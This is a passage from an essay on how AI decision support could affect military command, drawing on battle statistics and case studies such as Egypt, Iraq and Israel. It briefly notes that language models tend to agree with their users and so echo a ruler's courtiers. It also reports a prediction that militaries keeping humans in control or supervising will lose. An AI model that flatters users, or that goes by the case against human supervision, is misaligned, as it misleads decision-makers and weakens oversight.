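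Some scholars emphasize weapons. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) compared the decisive battles of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003 and found that control of the air predicted who won a war better than other well-known factors. But control of the air depends on trained pilots and sensible plans as well as aircraft, and an army that is already winning on the ground can help secure it by overrunning the enemy's airfields.

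Grauer's *Uncertain Victory* (2017) is more relevant to AI decision support because it examines how information management affects military power. But an army that handles information well probably also has officers who report honestly and staffs who know each other's work. Even a strong link between information management and victory would therefore reflect the whole organization, and software could supply only part of what makes that organization effective. Grauer has also compiled data on 492 major battles in 62 wars between 1900 and 2003, a much wider range of wars than HERO's database covers.

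### Rating decisions after the result is known

*The Importance of Decision-making in Major Combat Operations* (Czarnecki, 2015) attempts to measure decisions directly. Student officers on a US Naval War College course studied 96 operations and campaigns since 1939. They rated each on seven-point scales for success, for the speed and rationality of its decisions, and for six other qualities, including training, combat power and the handling of information. The decision rating correlated with success at 0.75, the highest of the seven qualities. Together, the seven accounted for 68% of the variation in success ratings (r² = 0.68), but only decisions and combat power made a clear separate contribution. The information rating correlated with success at 0.62 but added little once the model included the others.

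These figures are less remarkable because the officers knew how the campaigns had ended when they rated the decisions. An officer who knows that a campaign succeeded will tend to rate its decisions as rational, its training as good and its timing as right. The ratings hardly distinguish one quality from another. A single factor accounts for 88 percent of the variance the seven ratings share, and Czarnecki identifies that factor with success itself. Separate groups who rated the same operations agreed closely, with a correlation above 0.92, but they all knew the result, so their agreement does not rule out this bias.

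Even a little of this bias can produce a substantial correlation where there is no real effect. Suppose that leadership has no effect on who wins, and a historian has to say which side was better led in each of 100 battles. In 40 of them the evidence is thin and the historian picks the winner. In the other 60 the choice is unrelated to the result, so it matches the winner about half the time. The historian therefore picks the winner in about 40 + 30 = 70 battles. If attackers and defenders win equally often, and the historian favors each equally often, the correlation between judged leadership and victory is about 0.4.

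Historians can make the same mistake without statistics. In *Do Generals Matter?*, Nolan (2019) says he was surprised to conclude, while writing a history of how wars are won and lost, that generals matter far less than people usually think.

Researchers can avoid the bias by measuring leaders on something other than the battles whose outcomes they are trying to explain. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) did this for Union Army captains, who each led a company of about 100 men, using records of 2.2 million soldiers in the American Civil War. They estimated each captain's quality from how many of his soldiers deserted during weeks without fighting, allowing for the company's circumstances. In the 19 largest land battles, desertions over the day of battle and the next two days rose by 2.5 percent in companies with better-than-average captains and by 4.3 percent in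 the rest.

Ferrara and colleagues tested whether the captains caused the difference by looking at companies whose captain had died in the previous battle. Where the replacement was better, fewer men deserted in the next battle. Better captains stood no farther from the enemy and were more likely to be killed, so they did not reduce desertion by staying out of danger. The army was bad at spotting them and did not promote them faster.

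Leaders differ in ways that matter in battle, and researchers can measure these differences without knowing who won. The study measured captains' ability to keep frightened men together, which is part of carrying out a decision. It has no comparable measure of whether the army's generals chose the right plan.

### Armies choose their battles

An outnumbered general usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or a weak spot in the enemy's line. The outnumbered attackers in the database therefore had, as a group, better plans or better luck than a typical outnumbered army would have, and their victories make troop numbers look less important than they are.

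Helmbold and Khan found that the share of battles won by the attacker showed no long-term trend over 400 years, though weapons changed enormously in that time. One would expect this result if commanders waited for better odds before attacking when defense became stronger. The finding does not prove that they did, but such adjustments could keep the attacker's success rate about the same even when the difficulty of attacking changed greatly.

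A staff officer who talks a general out of a hopeless attack may save thousands of lives, but the database will not record that decision either. One explanation for democracies' success in war is that their leaders get better advice about decisions like this, including whether to go to war at all. Biddle and Long's data cannot settle whether that explanation is right, because they cover battles that were fought and not decisions to stay out of a war.

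### What the unexplained part contains

Biddle and Long's fullest model leaves 58 percent of the variation in losses unexplained. There are several problems with treating that share as an upper limit on the value of judgment, even for these 223 battles.

The unexplained 58 percent includes luck, terrain, the quality of weapons and mistakes in the records, so much of it is probably not judgment. Biddle and Long argue that random mistakes make real effects harder to find without creating false ones. This is a fair defense of their positive results if the mistakes are unrelated to the causes they studied. But every wrong casualty figure also adds to the unexplained part, which makes it less useful for estimating the effect of judgment. If mistakes made up 20 percentage points, 38 would remain for judgment, luck and everything else.

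Judgment may also account for part of the 42 percent that the model does explain. An army that promotes loyal officers over able ones will make worse decisions, and the model counts the damage as an effect of coups. If Israeli commanders chose better plans than their opponents, the model counts the benefit as an effect of culture. The unexplained 58 percent could therefore be too low a limit on the effect of judgment, as well as too high.

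Even a correct share of the variation would not say how much a good decision is worth. Suppose one battle in 50 offers a choice that doubles the attacker's loss-exchange ratio, and that choice is unrelated to everything else. The variation it adds to the natural logarithm of the ratio is

0.02 × 0.98 × (ln 2)² ≈ 0.009

The choice accounts for less than 1 percent of the total variation, little enough that a statistician could reasonably ignore it. Making the better choice would still halve the army's losses for the same damage to the enemy.

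These studies therefore set no reliable upper limit on what better advice could achieve. They also compare human commanders only with one another. If all the commanders missed the same opportunities, this would not appear as a difference in their results, and an adviser that noticed those opportunities could improve results by more than any difference between good and bad generals in the data.

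## Case studies of how governments and armies handle advice

Battle databases record who won and how many died, but not what advice a commander had received or what he did with it. Case studies can fill this gap, because a historian with the records of a meeting can often tell whether a warning reached the leader, who objected to a plan and who approved it. For Iraq's war with Iran, researchers even have tapes of Saddam Hussein talking to his generals. But case studies cover few wars, and researchers choose the cases knowing how each one ended. All the main cases here also predate modern AI or centered on a human analyst's warning, so any conclusions about AI decision support are inferences.

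### Who holds power and whether leaders agree

Strategic assessment is the process by which political and military leaders weigh their aims, their forces and their enemy before and during a war. Brooks (2008), in *Shaping Strategy*, asks why some governments do this well and others badly. She divides the process into four parts:

- Information sharing is how freely politicians and generals tell each other what they know about the army's abilities and plans.
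- Strategic coordination is how well they debate the costs and risks of different options together, and fit military plans to diplomacy and political aims.
- Structural competence is the army's ability to examine itself honestly and to judge foreign armies soundly.
- The authorization process settles who may approve or veto a plan.

Most of these practices are habits rather than written rules, so they can change when politics changes. Brooks traces them to whether politicians or generals have more power and how deeply the two groups disagree about security or the army's own affairs. If they share power and disagree, each side tries to control the process and claims the right to make the final decision. Generals keep what they know to themselves because knowledge gives them influence, and they avoid joint meetings where they might have to discuss it openly.

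| Who holds power | Leaders mostly agree | Leaders deeply disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Best case: open debate and clear decisions | Clear decisions and fairly good information, but weak debate |
| Both | Information flows, but coordination is weak and nobody clearly has the last word | Worst case: all four parts suffer |
| Generals | Clear decisions, but little attention to diplomacy | The same |

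On this theory, democracy does not guarantee good advice. Elected leaders who distrust their generals may supervise them so closely that frank discussion stops. An autocracy can do well if its rulers control the army and agree with it, as Brooks thinks North Vietnam's did. This challenges the idea that democracies win most of their wars because their leaders are better advised.

### Egypt in 1967 and 1973

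Brooks's most detailed study follows Egypt as relations between its politicians and generals changed. In the mid-1960s the president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was competing with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, for control of military policy. In May 1967 Nasser received a report that Israel was sending troops to its border with Syria. He soon learned the report was false but escalated anyway. He asked the United Nations to withdraw its troops from the Sinai Peninsula so that Egyptian forces could move in, and on May 22 he closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On June 5 Israel attacked Egypt's airfields, and within a day and a half Egypt had lost. Nasser later admitted he had not known how badly his forces would do.

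Nasser had already learned the truth about Israel's troop movements, so better intelligence about them would not have helped. He lacked an honest account of his own army, and the man best placed to give it was his rival. Software could in principle have checked units' claims of readiness against records of exercises, repairs and flying hours. But the armed forces kept those records, and Nasser could not count on getting them while he was losing the struggle for control. Brooks points out that a leader may want a better system of advice but be too weak to get one.

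Anwar Sadat, who became president in 1970, established control over the generals. He worked out a limited war plan with them, based on an analysis of what Egypt could do, and overruled the commanders who opposed it. In October 1973 Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in along a strip of the east bank. Israel recovered and crossed the canal in the other direction, but the war led to negotiations in which Egypt got the Sinai back. Egypt was an autocracy in both wars, so its type of government cannot explain the difference.

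Other things also changed. The disaster of 1967 had taught Egyptian officers a great deal about their weaknesses, and Sadat was a different man from Nasser, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new balance of power. Thomas Griffith of the National War College, reviewing *Shaping Strategy* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, adds that trouble from quarrels between politicians and generals is hard to predict and much easier to see afterwards. Brooks accepts that badly advised states sometimes get lucky and well-advised ones sometimes lose, though in nearly all of her eight cases the quality of assessment matched the result.

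### American plans for postwar Iraq

In Brooks's theory, the United States in 2003 is a case of politicians who dominate their generals but disagree with them. The government had no comprehensive plan for keeping order once Saddam's regime fell. The disorder that followed turned Iraqis against the occupation and fed an insurgency. Many analysts blame the poor planning on the rivalry between the State Department and the Pentagon, or on the abrasive personality of the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. Brooks thinks relations between politicians and the military would have made it likely anyway.

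*The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (Hoffman, 2009) lists what the planners failed to foresee, including the decay of Iraq's infrastructure, the cost of rebuilding, the need to guard huge stores of weapons, and the effects of purging members of the ruling party and dissolving the army. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had raised a related problem in public in February 2003, when he told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed such estimates.

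If a planner today asked an AI model what might go wrong after an invasion, it would probably give most of the items on Hoffman's list. That is weak evidence that a model would have done so in 2003, because today's models were trained on histories of the Iraq War. Even if it had, one more warning would have had little effect, judging by Shinseki's experience. AI might have helped more by reducing the work of writing postwar plans. Planners who are short of staff tend to work on the invasion first, and software could draft a detailed plan for guarding arms depots while they do. But the plan would still need soldiers to guard the depots, and the politicians and the general disagreed about the number of soldiers.

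### How fear of a coup weakens an army

Brooks mainly studies decisions at the top. Caitlin Talmadge's *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) examines what rulers do to their armies. It compares four practices in armies built to fight other armies and in armies built to keep the ruler safe.

| Practice | Army built for war | Army built to prevent coups | Why rulers fear the first kind |
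|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit | By loyalty, family or sect, sometimes at the expense of proven fighters | An officer who wins battles and his troops' loyalty could lead a plot |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Restricted, especially near the capital | Exercises teach useful skills and are an excuse to move armed units |
| Command | Commanders in the field decide, and each unit has one boss | Headquarters decides even small matters, and officers rotate often | Units could turn on the government before it noticed |
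| Information management | Officers talk freely to superiors and to each other | Spies watch officers, who avoid reporting bad news | Officers sharing battle reports could also be planning a coup |

Coup-proofing of this kind can make sense for a ruler. A coup can be over in hours, and a ruler who fails to prevent one rarely gets a second chance, whereas a foreign invasion usually leaves some time to respond. Talmadge expects coup-proofing where political institutions are weak, especially under one-man or military rule, and where the army has a history of conflict with the government. A perfectly informed ruler in that position might still choose a weak army, and if he asked an AI adviser how to stay in power, it might recommend one.

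South Vietnam offers unusually good evidence that these practices matter. Talmadge finds in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), that most of its army fought badly despite enormous American aid. The exception was the 1st Division, which political leaders treated differently in promotions, training, command and information. In several major battles it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. It had much the same recruits and equipment as the rest of the army, so neither national culture nor weapons can explain the gap. But it did no better than other units in South Vietnam's final collapse in 1975, which Talmadge regards as probably the strongest evidence against her theory. She later developed the research into *The Dictator's Army* (2015).

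### Iraq's war with Iran

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980, expecting to win within days. Bad advice from exiled Iranian officials had encouraged him to think that the new revolutionary government would collapse under pressure. An Iraqi general quoted in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* (Bharadvaj and Woods, 2022) recalled that the invasion plan sent nine divisions along nine roads with no main attack, which left them "weak everywhere." Choosing where to concentrate is the element of the modern system that advice could most easily improve, and a competent staff officer or a present-day AI model could have spotted the error. But Saddam sometimes imprisoned people who disagreed with him, and his advisers told him what he wanted to hear.

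Saddam's army had nearly all the features that Talmadge expects in an army built to prevent coups. A general remembered the rule of Saddam's Baath party as "better a good Ba'thist than a good soldier." The party's militia grew to half a million men during the war, and its members usually received about two months of training. Saddam forbade soldiers to retreat unless the enemy outnumbered them by a set ratio, and he later created a Punishment Corps to enforce this rule from behind the lines.

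The damage to information was just as serious. Commanders hid their losses because they feared execution, so headquarters saw no reason to reinforce the units that needed help most. Senior officers later said that news reports often reached them sooner than reports from their own front. By mid-1982 Iran had retaken most of the land it had lost, and it invaded Iraq that July. Iraq could not drive the Iranians out, although by 1984 it had 4,820 tanks to Iran's 1,000.

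Some Iraqi officers knew what was wrong. A month into the Iran-Iraq War, a staff colonel hinted to Saddam that his soldiers were "raw material" who needed better guidance. In July 1984 a brigadier general published a defense of basic training in an army journal. Talmadge finds it telling that anyone still had to make that case four years into the war.

Iraq also received advice from outsiders whose careers did not depend on Saddam. The United States supplied it with intelligence about Iranian forces, but American correspondence from February 1986 suggested that the Iraqis were "unable or unwilling" to act on it. This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to giving a distorted army a good AI system. The parallel is imperfect because the US secretary of state privately described the intelligence as limited, and Saddam had reason to be suspicious of it. Washington was secretly selling arms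 to Iran, and according to an American policy memo, a stalemate would serve US interests best. A ruler who relies on AI from a foreign supplier would have to worry about the supplier's motives in the same way.

### Why Iraq improved, and why it did not last

Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's southern tip, in 1986. After meetings with his generals in July 1986 and March 1987, Saddam changed how he ran the Republican Guard, which until then had mainly protected him. He promoted Guard officers for their performance in battle, stopped constantly rotating them and gave them more freedom to direct operations. He withdrew Guard units from the front to train on full-size copies of Iranian positions, with firing ranges open around the clock. He also let the branches of the military share information. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen.

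The results came slowly. Near Basra in early 1987, Guard units held their ground when regular units broke, but Iraqi counterattacks failed because tanks and infantry attacked separately. In April 1988 the Guard and two retrained regular divisions retook Faw in 35 hours, attacking by land and sea. Iraq then carried out four more successful offensives, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer.

At Faw, about 100,000 Iraqis attacked between 5,000 and 15,000 Iranians and used nerve gas against them. Iran was also running out of willing recruits. Bharadvaj and Woods attribute Iraq's survival more to foreign help than to its army becoming more professional. Talmadge answers that most of the foreign aid arrived between 1981 and 1983, and that Iraq had far more tanks for years without fighting any better. The timing she points to is good evidence that the reforms helped, but odds like those at Faw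 make it hard to say how much.

Kenneth Pollack, a specialist on Arab armies whom Talmadge cites at length, has a third view. He thinks the gains came mostly from better planning by the general staff, which wrote rigid scripts for the attacks, and that the troops learned little about tactics. If Pollack is right, a small group of good planners got much better results from soldiers of modest skill. That would be encouraging for AI decision support, which can draft and check plans. But the troops still had to rehearse the scripts for months, and Saddam had to let the staff write them.

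In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge argues that Saddam made the reforms because he changed his mind about what endangered his rule, not because he had learned more about how to fight. Around 1986 he seems to have decided that Iran was more dangerous to him than his enemies at home.

Saddam's other actions fit her explanation. While he was reforming the Republican Guard, he created a Special Republican Guard, staffed mostly by the old Guard's original members, to protect him in Baghdad. After the war he removed much of the leadership that had won it. By 1991 the Republican Guard was parking its tanks behind piles of loose sand in the desert. Armies do forget skills, but it would be strange for one to forget them this fast unless its ruler no longer wanted it to have them.

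Saddam's generals convinced him that he could not win by sitting in fixed defenses. In March 1987 one of them nervously explained that each battalion needed a month or more of training. Saddam's earlier responses to failure had included executing officers, as many as 300 of them around 1982. The generals' advice was probably necessary, because without it Saddam might have recognized the danger from Iran and still not known what to do about it. But he accepted it only when he feared losing the war more than he feared a capable army.

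Better information might still have sped up the change in one way. A ruler's view of a threat is partly a forecast, and Saddam's depended on reports from officers who hid their losses. If he had known the true state of the front in 1982, he might have begun the reforms sooner, but he might also have responded with more executions.

Some errors are in a leader's goals rather than his information. According to IDA, a research organization that works for the US government, both Saddam and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, judged how well their forces were fighting partly by how many casualties they suffered. Accurate figures on losses would not correct that mistake, because a leader who made it could take heavy losses as a sign that his forces were fighting well.

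### Failures to learn, anticipate and adapt

*Military Misfortunes* (1990), by Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, instead classifies failures by the task that an army failed to do. A failure to learn means ignoring available experience. The US Navy, for example, was slow to adopt convoys against German submarines in 1942, although Britain had shown their value. A failure to anticipate means not foreseeing a threat, such as the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. A failure to adapt means not coping when events differ from the plan. Cohen and Gooch call two of these together an aggregate failure, like that of the US Eighth Army when China attacked it in Korea in 1950. All three together are a catastrophic failure, like that of France in 1940.

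Cohen and Gooch identify the main failure, list the tasks that went undone and chart what each level of command did about them. For Pearl Harbor, they call the main failure the lack of a stout defense. They examine three tasks (passing on warnings, setting the right level of alert and coordinating the defense) and conclude that poor coordination explains the most of that failure.

In a skeptical 1990 review essay, also called *Military Misfortunes*, the military historian Robert Doughty points out that the method depends on first identifying the main failure, which historians dispute in most of these cases. He compares using the three categories to being a pathologist who can blame a death only on poor health, accident or suicide. He also thinks Cohen and Gooch give training too much credit for the Marines' better performance in Korea, since the Marines were fresh, nearly at full strength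 and close to a port. These are fair criticisms of the method as a way of explaining defeats, but the categories are still useful for thinking about AI because each failure involves a different kind of missing information.

AI decision support can help most with failures to learn. After Vietnam, the US Army deliberately stopped studying how to fight guerrillas. Hoffman quotes John Nagl, an expert on the subject, as saying that in 2003 most Army officers knew more about the American Civil War than about fighting guerrillas. An officer with a language model could have got a summary of the main lessons within minutes, which would have been much better than nothing, though no replacement for years of training.

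AI could also compare units. In Mosul in 2003 and Tal Afar in 2005, American commanders had some success by protecting the population and limiting their use of force. The US government did not adopt a similar strategy across Iraq until 2007. Software that compared attacks, civilian deaths and tips from residents across the country might have drawn attention to those two cities sooner. It would have needed to allow for differences between cities and for commanders' tendency to report that their own methods work.

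Iran shows how leaders can misjudge their own units when they already prefer one conclusion. In Talmadge's account, regular units that had trained under the Shah fought more skillfully in the first battles than the revolutionary volunteers did. Iran's leaders still credited the volunteers with stopping Iraq's invasion, and went on to rely on massed infantry attacks that killed tens of thousands of their own men. A fair comparison of the units' results could have corrected this belief, but the regulars were the old regime's army, and the leaders had political reasons not to want to hear that they were better.

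Failures to adapt are harder to fix because someone has to admit that the plan was wrong. Staffs could use software to record each assumption behind a plan and flag reports that contradict it. For instance, if a plan for Iraq assumed that local police would keep working, the software could show how many stations had closed. A commander would then be less likely to overlook the problem by accident. The software would help much less if a government were reluctant to admit the problem because it had promised the public a short war.

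### Warnings that commanders dismissed

Governments and armies often fail to anticipate a danger even though somebody saw it. Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. This belief was reasonable if Egypt wanted to defeat Israel outright. Sadat's limited plan did not require such aircraft, so the analysts were looking for signs of a different war. Israel had also raised its alert in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, which made the autumn warnings easier to doubt.

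The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack of October 7 and dismissed it. The document, which was about 40 pages long and which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall, described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen crossing into Israel in large numbers. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Many officials believed that Hamas could not carry out such an attack and did not want to.

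An AI system could probably have matched the exercise to the plan, but the analyst had already done that. The commanders rejected her conclusion because of what they believed about Hamas's intentions. A system trained on Hamas's past behavior might well have rated such an attack unlikely too, since Hamas had never carried out one on that scale. An AI warning might also have been easier to dismiss than one from an experienced analyst who could argue back.

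Most warnings of rare events are false alarms, which makes the dismissal less foolish than it now looks. In an invented example, an enemy launches a major attack in one month out of 200. A warning system raises the alarm in 80 percent of the months before an attack and in 5 percent of quiet months. Over 2,000 months, the system catches 8 of 10 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms in the 1,990 quiet months. Only 8 of the 108 alarms, or roughly 7 percent, are real. A commander who ignored every alarm would be right about 93 percent of them, and would look sensible until an attack came.

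Even a 7 percent chance of a massacre is a good reason to act. It could justify moving a few companies to the border or putting helicopters on alert, though not calling up the reserves every time. AI could help by attaching a rough probability to a warning and listing small precautions, so that commanders have options besides believing the warning or rejecting it. It could also send the warning, with the colonel's reasons for rejecting it, to someone outside the chain of command. This would give a second person the chance to disagree, though it would not guarantee a better decision.

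### How AI could bypass a distorted hierarchy

One argument for using AI in dishonest organizations is that it has no career to protect and no family for a dictator to threaten. It can also read every unit's original reports, while a human leader usually gets a summary of summaries.

A ruler could learn about many more problems if software read the front-line reports, skipping the intermediate levels. Suppose 90 percent of front-line units report their problems honestly, and four headquarters stand between them and the ruler. If each headquarters passes on 80 percent of the bad news it receives, the ruler hears about 37 percent of the problems (0.9 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.37). Software that reads the original reports would find 90 percent of the problems.

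The ruler loses that advantage, and knows less than before, if fewer than 37 percent of units report their problems once they know that his software reads every word. This could happen in an army like Saddam's. A captain might tell his colonel the truth and trust him to phrase it carefully for the general. The captain has less reason to be truthful if his exact words go straight to the ruler.

Software can catch some lies by checking reports against each other and against other evidence, such as drone pictures and fuel records. If a battalion reports no losses but its hospital is full, its report is suspect. These checks work best when only a few units lie. If every unit hides its losses, the reports will agree, and a system that treats agreement as confirmation will rate the false picture as more likely to be true.

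A ruler might also accept criticism from a machine that he would punish an officer for giving, because he can consult the machine in private and nobody else has to know that he doubted himself. But language models tend to agree with their users. If he kept rephrasing his question until he liked the answer, he would get the same advice his courtiers already give him, in more polished form.

### How AI could make one worse

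The ruler chooses the software, decides what goes into it and controls who sees the results. If he fears a coup, he may use it first to watch his own officers. Saddam had an intelligence officer eavesdrop on his corps commanders during the war. By one rough estimate, about a fifth of Iraq's active workforce in 1980 belonged to the army or to the agencies that policed the population. AI could do much of the eavesdropping for a fraction of the cost. Officers who know software is analyzing their calls will share even less with one another.

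AI could also remove one of the pressures that lead rulers to reform. Saddam gave his generals more freedom partly because he and his small staff lacked the communications and expertise to run a large war on several fronts from his palace. With software to track every brigade and draft its orders, he might have kept control for longer. His officers would then have had even less practice in making decisions, and would have been helpless if the enemy had cut the link to Baghdad.

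Brooks's theory suggests that politicians and generals who share power and distrust each other would also fight over AI. The army could keep its readiness data out of the president's system and build a separate one. Each side would then bring its own forecasts to meetings, and neither could check the other's data. Even where politicians are firmly in charge, an office that wanted a small invasion force could adjust the assumptions until the software's forecasts supported one. A skeptical general would then have to dispute those forecasts as well as the minister's views.

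Both accounts are plausible, and what the leader would do with the truth is the better guide to which will apply. Israeli commanders in 2023 surely wanted to stop an attack from Gaza but misjudged how likely one was, and better advice has a real chance of correcting that sort of error. American commanders in Iraq also wanted to succeed, and comparing cities earlier could have helped them change strategy sooner. Nasser probably wanted to know the state of his army in 1967, but he would have needed political power over Amer first. Saddam in 1980 did not want a more capable army, because he thought it might overthrow him.

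Advice cannot settle who has the final say over a plan, make promotions fair, or stop officers from fearing their ruler. A leader has to change those things. AI decision support may therefore help most in armies that already report fairly honestly, and widen their lead over coup-proofed ones, much as Biddle expects new weapons to favor armies that use the modern system. But if Pollack is right about 1988, a frightened dictator who lets a few good planners do their work can quickly get a lot out of a mediocre army, and AI could make those planners easier to find.

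## The dispute over machine prediction and human judgment

To plan the recapture of Faw, the Iraqi general staff needed estimates of where the Iranians were and how they would react, and Saddam had to decide how many lives the peninsula was worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, call these estimates "prediction" and use "judgment" for decisions about the value of outcomes. They argue that AI makes prediction easier but leaves judgment to people, so it will make people more important in war. They returned to the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). If they are right, AI decision support will most help armies that already have capable people throughout the ranks.

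### From cheap prediction to more important people

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument has four premises:

1. AI predicts. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, about the present (is that shape in the photograph a tank?) as well as the future. In 2020 they put nearly every impressive achievement of AI under this heading, including translation and winning at Go.
2. A decision takes more than prediction. It also takes data, judgment about how good or bad each outcome would be, and action.
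3. When a product gets cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable. Cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Cheap predictions raise the demand for data, and for people who can judge what to do about them.
4. War is short of good data and clear judgment. Reports are sparse or false, the enemy tampers with them, and politicians, generals and allies disagree about what they want.

An invented example shows how prediction and judgment differ. Software reports a probability p that a column of trucks is carrying ammunition and not refugees. Let B be the value of destroying the ammunition and C the harm of killing the refugees. On average, a strike does more good than harm if

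pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(B + C)

A commander who thinks the harm would be three times as large as the benefit needs p to be above 75 percent. One who thinks it would be nine times as large needs p to be above 90 percent. If the software reports 80 percent, the first strikes and the second holds fire, although they agree on the facts. More data about the trucks could change p but could not show which ratio is right.

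Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they offer and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon fires on the wrong people) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

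Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make armies more complex. If leaders can write down their judgment in advance, machines can apply it everywhere and power moves to the top. But Goldfarb and Lindsay think that in most of war every case is different, so whoever receives a prediction has to judge it on the spot. A corporal would need to understand the local politics, notice when the data are unreliable and sometimes repair the software. More people would have a say in each decision and could block it.

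The enemy also has a reason to change the problem the AI is good at solving. It can pursue aims nobody expected, poison the data or put its forces where attacking them would cause a scandal. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although many people expect it to make them faster.

### Doubts about the argument

Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgment" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They would call a general's correct guess about where the enemy will attack a prediction, though people praise it as good judgment. The Israeli commanders who dismissed the warning about Hamas in 2023 made a bad prediction in this sense, since they surely agreed that a massacre would be terrible. AI could therefore take over much of what soldiers admire in great commanders without proving Goldfarb and Lindsay wrong.

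The comparison with bread and butter can also fail. Suppose better sensors and software moved nearly every estimate about trucks above 95 percent or below 50. The two commanders would then almost always make the same choice, and their different values would hardly matter. So although more predictions raise the demand for judgment, greater accuracy can lower it. The conclusion may still hold for war, because an enemy that hides and lies will keep many estimates between 50 and 95 percent, but it would then depend on the enemy's behavior rather than on a general rule of economics.

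Software might also supply some of the judgment. Staff officers already spend much of their time working out what their commander would want, and a model given the commander's orders and past decisions could do the same. In an article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay leaves open whether some components of judgment can never be automated. Someone would still have to set the priorities that the software imitated and answer for the results.

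Other writers think speed will matter more than any of this. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will control at least the decisive opening battles of future wars, and that any military that keeps people in control, or even supervising, will lose. Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) also expects the ability to decide well and fast to be decisive, but would vary the amount of human control with the pace of events and the risk of escalation. The case for speed is strong in missile defense, where a person may have seconds to react and leaders can set the rules beforehand, but much weaker in campaign planning, where staffs have days.

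Analysts also disagree about the size of staffs. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that headquarters grew as armies collected more data, and they expect coordination to get harder. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends smaller staffs with AI agents, partly because China plans to attack American headquarters and the networks that connect them. Both could be right if a headquarters needed fewer people but each person had to know more.

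### Fast drafts and unmade choices

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes how the staff there used language models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, in campaign planning. The command prepares forces for war, but it also manages the alliance with Japan, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy.

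The planners asked the models for a scheme to organize all this work. The schemes they got were tidy and defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually because it favored one role at the expense of the others. Drafts took so little effort to produce that the planners could compare many and study where each failed. They decided that no single scheme would fit and recommended that the commander keep three separate roles, each with its own priorities.

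Denzel concludes that AI speeds up synthesis but cannot set priorities. When there are not enough troops or money for every objective, somebody has to choose which ones will suffer, and Denzel argues that analyzing the data cannot settle that choice. The danger is that a balanced plan that covers every objective without ranking them looks finished, so a commander may approve it without noticing that nobody has set priorities. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several versions of a plan and explain where each one fails.

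This is one planner's account of one headquarters, with no comparison to planning without AI. It also combines a claim about authority with a claim about ability. Denzel is right that a model has no authority to decide what an army should sacrifice, but it is harder to show that a model cannot recommend priorities well. Anyone can ask a model to name a single main effort and defend it, and facts bear on the answer. For example, a port too shallow for supply ships is probably not worth many lives. The war games that *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes would test this ability better than an essay can. Denzel's practical warning holds whether or not models have this ability, because AI will make it easier for staffs that dislike choosing to produce plans that avoid a choice.

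### Whether models can handle the unprecedented

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make a more radical objection in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, which draws general rules from many past cases, while command requires abduction, which proposes an explanation for incomplete or puzzling evidence.

Hunter and Bowen hold that more data and computing power will not produce a machine that can command, because induction cannot replace the kind of reasoning command requires. Suppose scouts hear tank engines at night, but photographs the next morning show an empty road. The enemy may have hidden the tanks, driven them away or played a recording. A commander has to think of these explanations, including ones that no army has met before, and decide which to act on.

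Critics often object that models only repeat patterns and therefore fail when something unprecedented happens. People said this about older systems, and it was a fair description of many of them. Software that learned to recognize tanks from labeled photographs could easily miss one under unfamiliar camouflage. Goldfarb and Lindsay had such systems in mind when they warned that an enemy would "go beyond the training set."

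It is no longer true in general that AI can only copy existing solutions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models had no solutions to copy.

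These results also weaken Hunter and Bowen's argument about logic. Training a model by induction on enormous amounts of text does not limit it to inductive reasoning. To find a counterexample, a model has to propose an object that nobody has described and work out whether it qualifies, which is at least close to abduction. The results leave open the narrower claim that models may be worse at such reasoning when the evidence is thin and nobody can check the answer.

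### What carries over from mathematics to war

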